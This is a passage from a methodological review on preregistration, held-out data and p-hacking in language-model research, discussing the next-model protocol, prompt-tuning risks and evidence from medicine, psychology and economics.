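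The ImageNet and Arena findings are compatible. The ImageNet study compared published models on a large test set and mainly tested whether their order held. On the Arena, the scores are noisier, close rivals are separated by a few points, and companies could withhold the scores they didn't like. In the earlier results, selection inflation was also far larger when Hu and Tang's loop kept reusing 16 items than on the 500-task benchmark that Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues studied. The reassuring ImageNet results may not apply to the forty-layer study, because it has 800 statements and an effect of perhaps 5 points.

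Those results also leave out the harm done when a model adapts to one kind of question. When Singh, Nan and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model had adapted to the kind of question people ask on Arena. A new test set built the same way would not reveal this, because it would contain the same kind of question.

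### Choosing between fresh data, a correction and a controlled holdout

Fresh data are the best choice whenever the researcher can get them, and the only remedy if she has already used the held-out set in ways she can't reconstruct. They are often easy to produce when a program generates the test items. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) is a preprint on whether a model that takes over a conversation picks up the style of the model that began it. Each conversation starts from a short opening request. Tian explored one set of openings, froze the hypotheses, and tested them on 140 others.

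When fresh items are too expensive, the choice depends on what is still undecided:

- If she can list every test before seeing any result, she can run them all on the same held-out set and apply Holm, or Benjamini-Hochberg if a later stage will check the findings.
- If only the stopping point is open, she should use a confidence sequence.
- If a later test will depend on an earlier result, someone else should hold the data and answer only "pass" or "fail", with the number of attempts fixed in the plan.
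- If she has only the discovery data and followed an exact selection rule, she can use selective inference, provided a method exists for that rule.

In the forty-layer study, she might want the option to try up to three more layers if layer 23 fails. She would plan for up to four attempts, test each at the 1.25 percent level instead of 5 percent, and stop at the first pass. The stricter level would make each interval about 27 percent wider. Dividing the 800 statements into four sets of 200, one for each attempt, would double the width, and she would still have to correct for four attempts.

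## Confirming a result on a model released after the plan

Controls on held-out data work only if researchers can't get the data early. Many studies can't prevent this because a language model produces their data. For example, a researcher might have a model label a thousand food diaries and then test a hypothesis on the labels. Anyone with an account can get those labels at any time, so the researcher could see them before registering the study.

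Preregistration is stronger in a drug trial than in a study of an already available AI model, because investigators can't know how patients will respond before treating them. With an available model, a researcher can run the whole study in an afternoon, change the prompt until the result looks right, register that version and run it again. The registry's date will be genuine, and she will have followed her plan. Under Vaccaro's template, she would disclose her pilot work and attest that data collection has not begun, but nobody can check either statement.

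Vaccaro argues that the low cost of an experiment makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from trying one version after another. She is responding to Horton and colleagues, who in 2023 saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She also points out that researchers widely endorse registries for meta-analyses, even though anyone can redo a meta-analysis of published studies for almost nothing. These are good reasons to commit in advance, but they don't make the commitment any easier to verify.

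### Tuning a model until it agrees

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes researchers who keep changing a prompt until the output supports the conclusion they want, perhaps without realising it. The prompt is one part of the configuration, along with the model, the sampling settings and the answer format.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far such tuning can go. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies and wrote 2,361 hypotheses that researchers might test with the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right on economics than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from human labels with those from 18 language models under several prompts. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect in 94.4 percent of the cases where the human labels showed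 none. Where the human labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent.

Those figures describe someone who searches for a wrong answer. A researcher who picks a reasonable configuration at random can also get one, and Baumann and colleagues put that risk at about 31 percent for the best models they tested and 50 percent for the smallest. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real effect. Error rates approached 70 percent when the p-value was close to 0.05. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in risk that their analysis explained, so careful prompting offers little protection. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

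### The next-model protocol

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, a preprint from June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose confirming the result on a model that nobody can use yet:

1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as necessary.
2. Register them, together with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
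3. Wait for the first eligible model released after the registration.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model without changing it.

The researcher can still tune her configuration to get the result she wants, but only on models whose results won't be used to test the claim. The protocol therefore relies on her having no access to the new model when she registers, and on the fact that a configuration tuned on one model often fails on the next.

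The preprint includes a template for AsPredicted, a registry with a short form. Most of its entries, such as exact prompts and rules for invalid answers, belong in any plan for a language-model study. These are the additions that matter for a future model:

| Field | What the researcher adds |
|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No answers from the confirmatory model exist, because its developer has not released it |
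| Hypothesis | Which model families and versions are eligible, and how to choose among them |
| Exclusions | The share of invalid answers at which she abandons a model and moves to the next, and any other test it must pass |
| Other | Any follow-up models, and what to do if a new family appears or a developer withdraws a model |

An outsider should be able to read the rule and decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest concrete conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. These also mean the researcher doesn't have to accept a poor model just because it was released next.

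### A test with two effects that do not exist

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which any effect would be false. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before language models were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. It counted as a false effect if a configuration labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI.

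In the second, models read what a person ate on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The imagined researcher wants to show that a diet programme between the two days worked, but there was no programme, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. The threshold for a false effect was naming the later day in 53 percent of answers across 100 pairs of days.

They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One configuration hinted at the wanted answer by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. Others added worked examples, changed the sampling settings or presented ten items at a time. Whenever a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model that gave valid answers. It did not in 17 of 23 cases in the review task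 (73.9 percent) and 32 of 44 in the diet task (72.7 percent).

Fourteen of the models predate the registration of 25 March 2026, so most of this evidence is retrospective. Grok 4.20 was the first model eligible for the preregistered run. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was too recent to be on the registered list of pilot models. Including it doesn't make the protocol look better than it is, since all five false effects from GPT 5.3, the model before it, also disappeared on Grok 4.20.

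The preprint states that the later models did not exist at the time of the registration. For Grok 4.20, this depends on what counts as a release. *xAI* (2026), the model's page on OpenRouter, the service the researchers used, dates it to 31 March. But xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) show that it went live on 10 March, 15 days before the registration. Nothing suggests that the researchers had tried it, and the result doesn't depend on it, because all seven false effects also vanish if Claude Opus 4.7 counts as the next model. But someone who wanted to cheat could register a model that was already available elsewhere, so the rule should require that no developer or reseller has offered it to the public in any form.

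### How much chance alone would remove

An effect that arose by chance will usually vanish in any new test, whether or not the model is new. The preprint doesn't estimate how often this happens, but readers could estimate it from the published results.

Suppose a model answered the diet questions by flipping a coin. It would name the later day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31 percent of the time, so about 69 percent of its false effects would vanish in an independent rerun. The observed figure, 72.7 percent, is hardly higher. Reviews have no equivalent of a coin flip, because the right answer is always "human". But if a configuration's result on one model had no connection with its result on the next, false effects would return only as often as any valid result reaches the bar. A recount of the results for both tasks gives these figures:

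| | Review task | Diet task |
|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 197 | 184 |
| Results that reach the bar | 23 (11.7%) | 44 (23.9%) |
| Expected to vanish if successive models' results are unrelated | 88% | 76% |
| Actually vanished | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| 95% interval given in the preprint | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

In the diet task, false effects vanished about as often as they would if successive models had nothing in common. Researchers want this from an independent test, but it means that the 72.7 percent mostly reflects how high the threshold is. In the review task, about 26 percent of false effects returned, more than twice the 12 percent expected under independence, so some configurations probably mislead several models in the same way. If the diet cases were coin flips and the review cases were independent across models, about five of the seven cases in the preregistered run would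 vanish, close to the observed six.

These comparisons assume that every result is independent, which can't be quite right because all the models were tested on the same items and some configurations are nearly identical. The intervals rely on the same assumption, so they are probably too narrow.

The diet bar is far below statistical significance, which Thomas and colleagues note would require 59 percent in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Only two of the 184 diet results reach that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas coin flips would produce about eight. The tuning in this task therefore produced mostly small fluctuations, not the significant findings that a p-hacker needs. The researchers chose the low bar to detect shifts of about 3 points with 100 items, and they report that the protocol's success rate holds up under other bars unless they are very low.

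Whether the new model itself provides any protection depends on why the false effects appeared. If they were due to chance in a particular set of 100 items, they would disappear when the same model was tested on 100 fresh ones, with no need to wait for a release. If a prompt exploits a quirk of one model, fresh items won't help, but a different model may. The researchers could test this by rerunning each successful configuration on the same model with fresh items that also contain no effect. If about three-quarters of the false effects vanished, the new model would be adding little protection, but if most persisted, it would be providing most of the protection. The experiment would be easy to run for the diet task, because the researchers used only 100 of the 9,161 available pairs of days.

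The published results contain a rough substitute. Two pairs of configurations differ only in top-p, a setting that limits the model to its more likely words. They all use temperature 0, at which the model should always choose the most likely word, so top-p should make no difference and each pair is almost a repeat. In the diet task, 15 of the results that reached the bar have a valid partner on the same model, and 10 of those partners also reached it. In the review task, 6 of 7 partners did. A simple repeat therefore removes far fewer false effects than a new model did, which counts in the protocol's favour. But the partners saw the same items, so this comparison can't show how many results would have reached the bar again on new ones.

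### Strategic choices, true effects and waiting

A researcher who knows about the protocol may look for a configuration that will pass it. Thomas and colleagues simulated registering either the configuration with the strongest false effect on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often so far. In both tasks, at least 60 percent of the false effects still disappeared.

She could also make only one company's models eligible and hope that they share a weakness. In the review task, presenting ten reviews at a time led Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to mistake human reviews for AI writing, and Sonnet 4.6 misjudged 11 to 13 percent of them. Among Anthropic's models alone, four of eight false effects carried over. The numbers for single companies are small, but they are a good reason to include models from several companies.

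Waiting for a newer model without committing to a configuration would not be enough. On four of the six models released after the registration, at least one configuration still produced a false effect, and a researcher who is free to search needs only one. The same problem arises if she secretly registers many configurations and publishes only the successful one. For 15 of the 18 models with valid results in the diet task, at least one of the eleven configurations reached the threshold. AsPredicted blocks near-identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. These policies discourage this practice but can't rule it out.

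To check whether the protocol also removed true effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diet data so that the later day really was lower in 55 to 95 percent of pairs. When one model had detected an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on resampled data. The intervals overlapped at every effect size, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest loss of power.

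The low threshold also makes true effects easier to detect. If a model's answers match the truth 60 percent of the time on average, it has about a 94 percent chance of reaching 53 percent on 100 items, but only a 62 percent chance of reaching 59 percent. A researcher can make the test both strict and powerful by using more items. With 400 items, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level falls to about 54 percent, and the chance of detecting the same effect rises to about 99 percent.

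The wait for the next model is usually short. Someone who registered a plan on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5. The longest gap was 49 days, over the winter. The wait can be much longer under a narrower rule, such as one that requires a model from a particular developer. In the study's list, Google released no eligible model between 19 February and 19 May 2026, and the one it released in May gave too few valid answers for the diet task.

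### Where the method fits

The method suits claims that should hold for more than one model. When a language model is used only to measure something else, such as the calories in a food diary, a conclusion that doesn't hold with the next model is unreliable. The method also suits predictions about future models. In an early example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* published formulas in May 2024 for predicting the abilities of stronger models from those of weaker ones, and by September had checked them on new releases, including Llama 3.1-405B. The paper reports that the predictions held.

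Two models may agree on a wrong result because they share a bias. For labelling tasks, a small set of human labels is a more direct check. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, analyses using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent for analyses that combined human and model labels without a correction. However, an analysis with so few labels will miss many true effects.

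A failure to replicate on the next model is also ambiguous when the claim is about models themselves. In the study of sign errors, an edit flipped many wrong signs in four models but hardly any in Phi-4. If Phi-4 had been the next eligible release, a true finding about the other four would have looked false. To confirm a claim about one model, the researcher needs to test that model on fresh items.

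Safety tests before a release usually can't be confirmed on a later model. A developer who needs to know whether a model will help with a dangerous request can't wait for its successor, and the successor's answers would be weak evidence of how the current model behaves. The developer can instead freeze the procedure and test the same model on new items written by someone else.

When an AI agent does the analysis, researchers may have another option that doesn't require a new model. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes selective replay, which reruns the agent and its analysis on subsamples of the data to estimate how much more readily the agent picks an analysis when the result looks favourable. It then corrects the reported result for that tendency. The method relies on rerunning the agent many times from the same starting point, which researchers can't do with a human analyst.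 According to the paper, an agent's own caution about p-hacking gives no statistical guarantee.

As it stands, the forty-layer study doesn't fit the protocol, because layer 23 belongs to one network and the next model may have a different number of layers. If the researcher wants to claim that her method works in other models, she can register the selection rule, the alteration and the pass mark for the next model whose weights are public, then use the rule to choose a layer in that model.

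## Whether locking reduces false findings, and the objections to it

Testing on independent data mathematically removes selection inflation, but this doesn't prove that locking plans leads researchers to publish fewer false findings. They may write vague plans or ignore them. Those who lock their plans may also have already been the most careful in their field, so a lower rate of false findings among them might not be due to locking. Most of the evidence on the practical effect comes from medicine, psychology and economics.

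Researchers can rarely count false findings directly, because they would need to know which findings are true. Instead they count positive results, or p-values just below 0.05. Either count can drop for reasons unrelated to false findings, so researchers need to check each comparison for other explanations.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

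Registration required the later investigators to declare their primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that benefit as the main result, 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 percent) would have looked successful, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is about the same share as before 2000. This is the paper's best argument that registration had an effect, but it doesn't show that the earlier investigators chose their main results this way.

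Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin accept that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because about 60 percent of trials in each period used a placebo.

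Kaplan and Irvin's tables contain two further reasons for caution. First, they counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, even if it had started years earlier. Twelve of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they can't have registered before they began. Second, five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from any cause, compared with at most one of the later trials. Investigators have little room to redefine death as an outcome, so a real decline here would suggest that the later treatments were less effective. The difference isn't statistically significant, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish what caused the trend.

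Investigators also don't always comply with a requirement to register. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a systematic review, combines eight sets of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005. Investigators had registered 622 of the 938 trials, or 66 percent.

### Registered reports in psychology

The largest difference comes from registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

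A figure of 96 percent is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of about 96 percent. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier conference abstract, points out that studies in psychology are notorious for low power. The 44 percent is much easier to explain. It is what one would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true and the tests had 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-positive rate:

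0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44.

Unpublished studies could explain the whole gap, however. Suppose ordinary studies also get positive results 44 percent of the time, and that every positive result is published but only one negative result in thirty is. Then 96 percent of published results will be positive, even though nobody has altered an analysis. Scheel and colleagues name both publication bias and inflated false-positive rates as plausible causes, and their comparison can't separate the two. Researchers may also prefer registered reports for hypotheses they consider doubtful.

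The difference may disappear with ordinary preregistration, which comes without a promise of publication. Researchers compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. On average, 69 percent of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68 percent in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, which should help them detect true effects and could hide a drop in false positives. But the two groups still had similar rates of positive results after the researchers adjusted for sample size. The researchers also used different rules to find the relevant results in each group, so the comparison isn't exact.

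A company that preregisters an AI evaluation can still choose not to publish the results if the model does badly, so a promise to publish may matter as much as the preregistered plan.

### Registration with and without a plan

Economists often register an experiment without saying how they will analyse it, which makes it possible to compare registration alone with registration that includes a full analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised experiments in 15 leading journals for *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

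They looked for results that cluster just past the threshold for significance. Each test statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. Without manipulation, about as many values should fall just below 1.96 as just above it. If researchers keep adjusting their analyses until one is significant, more values will fall just above 1.96 than just below it.

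Among the 3,870 values that Brodeur and colleagues found between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered experiments were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be significant than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among preregistered experiments, those with a full analysis plan were about 10 percentage points less likely to have a result just above the threshold than those without one, and four of the five versions of this comparison were statistically significant. Journals also seemed to favor significant results less when experiments had a plan. For these experiments, a significant result was an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one, compared with 2.09 times for preregistered experiments without a plan. The published version, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), reaches the same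 conclusions.

Registration alone may achieve little because researchers have to do little to register. They can state only in general terms that an experiment will take place. Brodeur and colleagues also counted an experiment as preregistered if it was registered before the trial ended, and only 29 articles met the stricter condition of registration before the trial began. The American Economic Association's journals required registration of field experiments from January 2018, but only 35 percent of the test statistics in those journals came from preregistered articles.

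Full plans could also appear to help because careful economists with research assistants are more likely to write them, and these economists might have avoided p-hacking anyway. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal, the year and several facts about the authors, but couldn't adjust for how careful they were. Their measure of a full plan was also crude, because any attached document counted. Randomised experiments show less p-hacking than other methods in economics, so registration has less to reduce.

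Their paper cites a similar result from medicine. In an unpublished 2015 study, Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals required registration, and found no evidence of a change near the significance thresholds. This fits poorly with a large effect of registration on the heart trials, but it would be consistent with a benefit that depends on detailed plans.

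### What becomes of the plans

Many preregistered plans leave too much undecided. Brodeur and colleagues report that Ofosu and Posner analyzed 195 plans that political scientists and economists registered between 2011 and 2016, and concluded that the plans weren't comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

Other researchers have checked whether published papers match their plans. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a report on a 2024 workshop at the Royal Society, summarises a check by Claesen and colleagues. They examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*:

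- Only 3 of the 27 either followed the plan completely or disclosed every deviation.
- 14 included analyses that were not in the plan, and only 3 of those 14 said so.
- 5 left out results of planned analyses, and 2 of those 5 disclosed or explained it.

Some of the deviations were trivial or debatable, and an undisclosed deviation doesn't make a finding false. But a reader who trusted the badge would not have known which results came from planned tests.

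In 2024 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that had seemed to offer direct support for preregistration. The paper reported that new findings in the social sciences replicated at a high rate when laboratories used large samples, preregistration and transparent methods. According to the retraction notice, it wrongly stated that the analyses behind its main claim were preregistered, and its authors had chosen some measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction removes a prominent piece of evidence that preregistration works, though it doesn't show that preregistration fails. It also shows that a false statement about preregistration can pass peer review, even in a paper on research methods by advocates of preregistration.

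### Machine-learning researchers with a plan

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted preregistration to machine learning and watched six PhD students use it. Their template has two forms. The first is an analysis plan, in which the researcher records the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the methods she will compare the model with, all before training. She fills in the second after training and validation but before the test, freezing the selection by recording the finished model and any changes to the first form.

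They illustrate the need for the first form with an earlier study of how far posts spread on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would receive at least ten reposts was close to 100 percent accurate. Few posts reach ten reposts, so a model can be right almost every time by always predicting "no". When the researchers used the same data to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks during training could publish the first as a success without misusing the test set.

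In the sessions, each student had 90 minutes to fill in the forms and build a model that predicted depression in teenagers from survey answers. The students could choose among 12 outcomes and 24 predictors. Beforehand, they received data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study each variable without seeing which ones predicted depression.

Several students found it hard to commit to one approach. One planned to fill gaps in the data with either the mean or the most common value, without saying which. Another registered the mean, later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Hofman and colleagues had to remind several students to settle on one approach. They think some would otherwise have tried both classification and regression and kept whichever did better in training.

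They then asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again. Those three had just used the protocol and heard the reasons for it, and two had praised its benefits.

This was a small study without a comparison group, so it can't show whether the protocol reduced errors. The students also answered a hypothetical question, and they might behave differently with a real paper at stake. To measure the effect, someone would have to randomly assign research teams to lock their plans or leave them open, give them data in which the truth is known, and count the false claims. If 30 percent of teams with open plans and 10 percent of teams with locked plans made a false claim, the experiment would need about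 60 teams in each group for 80 percent power. AI agents could make this experiment affordable, although the result might not apply to people.

Studies that list their own failed predictions don't show whether locking reduces false findings either. Agarwal and colleagues reported six missed checks, which makes their paper more credible because many researchers would have left them out. But the missed checks don't show how many false claims the team would have made without a plan. A team that makes bolder predictions will list more failures, whatever its error rate.

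### Discovery depends on surprises

The psychologist Richard Shiffrin argued against the general use of preregistration in a talk whose abstract appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*. In his view, most scientific progress comes from unexpected results that scientists explain afterwards, using judgement rather than uniform statistical rules. This objection is especially strong in interpretability, where researchers often don't know what to look for until they see it. For example, McCann's most useful finding about a tiny transformer came from a planned method that failed.

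Bayesian Spectacles accepts the premise but not the conclusion, because a plan still lets researchers explore, as long as they check what they find on new data. The post also describes a way to keep some flexibility within a confirmatory study. A colleague shuffles the key outcome, and the researcher uses the shuffled data to choose a suitable model before applying it to the real data. In the forty-layer study, a colleague could shuffle the labels "true" and "false" while the researcher decides how to treat very short statements. She would see any technical problems without seeing which decision favours her claim.

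The objection still partly holds, because a plan can discourage exploration without forbidding it. According to PLOS Blogs, speakers at the Royal Society workshop worried that researchers might report only the model they had planned, feel unable to leave a bad plan, or abandon a promising idea after one failed test. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and say they have often deviated from their own plans. This attitude helps only if reviewers also accept such deviations.

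One of these co-authors, Miriah Meyer, thinks preregistration could harm research in which people design a tool and refine the problem as they go. The paper as a whole recommends it for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but expresses less certainty about its value for design work. A staged evaluation ends with a controlled experiment, but its early stages, in which researchers try prompts and invent measures, are close to design work and can stay almost entirely open.

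### Weak theories and poor measures

Hofman and colleagues cite Szollosi and colleagues for the criticism that preregistration often has little to do with a larger problem, weak theory. For example, if a theory implies only that some layer of the model represents truth, almost any result will fit it, and registering the prediction doesn't make the test harder. If a theory implies that the effect must appear at layer 23 and nowhere else, finding it only there is impressive whether or not the researcher registered the prediction. Preregistration seems to add nothing in either case.

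The first half of this argument is right. A plan can't make a vague claim informative. Locking also can't prevent some failures in interpretability, such as two circuits that explain the same results equally well. Hofman and colleagues add that a researcher can preregister a measure that has little to do with real-world success.

The second half holds only if readers can see that the theory left the researcher no choices. Few theories in interpretability are that precise. Most predictions depend on a metric, an ablation and a threshold that the theory doesn't specify, and readers need to know whether the researcher chose them before or after seeing the results.

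Chris Donkin, a co-author of some of this criticism, argued at the workshop that preregistration replaces one arbitrary reason for choosing an analysis (a small p-value) with another (it was announced in advance). PLOS Blogs replies that choosing an analysis for its p-value isn't arbitrary. If many researchers fix their analyses in advance for poor reasons, some will overstate the effect and others will understate it, but if they all choose the smallest p-value, most of the errors will be in the same direction.

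Hofman and colleagues cite a related criticism from Devezer and colleagues, that reusing data isn't always harmful. They agree that the harm depends on what the researcher learned from the data. Before completing their first form, the researcher may check for missing values and look at each variable's range, but not at how the variables relate to the outcome. In the forty-layer study, the researcher could safely know that the statements contain duplicates, but not which layer scored best.

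### Good statistics without a plan

A statistician might object that the timing of a decision doesn't matter if the analysis is sound. A researcher could report everything she tried, correct for the number of tests, publish a multiverse analysis, or use Bayesian methods, which weigh hypotheses by their probability and don't rely on p-values.

Corrections can't cover forking paths, because nobody can count them. Bayesian methods have a similar problem, according to Bayesian Spectacles. Suppose a researcher would initially have given odds of 1 to 20 that layer 23 represents truth. Her data make the hypothesis ten times more likely relative to the alternative, so the odds become 1 to 2, or about 33 percent. But she first thought of layer 23 because of these data, and it now seems a natural candidate. If she therefore starts from even odds and applies the same data, she gets 10 to 1, or about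 91 percent. She has then counted the data twice, once informally in setting her starting odds and once in the calculation. A record of what she believed beforehand protects against this.

The objection is stronger where other safeguards already limit a researcher's choices. On a benchmark with a fixed measure and a test set held by someone else, a preregistered plan does little to make the headline score more reliable. Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most when truly new data are hard to get. If a company runs a model on fresh data every day, overfitting will eventually show.

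### Ritual and delay

Preregistration could do harm if a badge leads readers to trust a study more and check it less. Researchers would then fill in the form with as little detail as possible to earn the badge. The economics results fit this worry, since registration without a plan made no measurable difference. The undisclosed deviations in *Psychological Science* fit it too. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman's post about the study with six students, one of the study's co-authors calls preregistration an honour system and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

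This is a good reason to read plans, and experience in medicine shows that readers can do so routinely. Reviewers there still assess registered trials for biased reporting, according to PLOS Blogs. The same post quotes Fiona Fidler as remarking that journal policies usually have a trivial effect on research quality, so even a modest benefit from preregistration would compare well. But if few people check the plans, a preregistration badge may mislead more readers than it helps.

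Delay is a more serious problem for AI evaluation than for most sciences. A developer may have only days to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a finding about last year's model may interest nobody. The length of the delay depends on the kind of lock. A registered report has to pass peer review before the study begins, which can take months, although PLOS Blogs describes a scheme, Peer Community in Registered Reports, that schedules reviewers in advance and aims to reduce each review to days. Preregistration needs no reviewer, and a researcher with one claim and an existing test script can write a short plan in an afternoon.

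If a model appears to be attacking other computers, its developer should act on the first credible evidence and do the confirmatory study later. Urgency is a poor excuse for acting before that study when the claim is reassuring. A developer who changes the threshold until a model passes a safety test saves little time, and the false result may affect everyone who uses the model.

### Objections to freezing a selection

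Most of these arguments concern the analysis plan and apply only weakly to a frozen selection. A researcher can freeze layer 23 without a theory or a prediction, and she can explore the discovery data for as long as she likes before and afterwards, so Shiffrin's surprises can still happen there. Freezing takes only minutes, and it is harder to reduce to a ritual because anyone with the frozen file can check whether the test used the layer, probe and threshold it contains.

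The evidence for freezing combined with independent data is also more direct. Using separate data removed the false result that Kriegeskorte and colleagues got from random numbers, and it removed the average bias from the gains Hu and Tang reported. Neither outcome depended on how honest or careful the researchers were.

The main drawback of locking is the need for separate data, because the researcher can't use the statements she holds back to choose a layer. If she has only 200 statements, she can reasonably use them all for discovery and publish layer 23 as a hypothesis for someone else to test.
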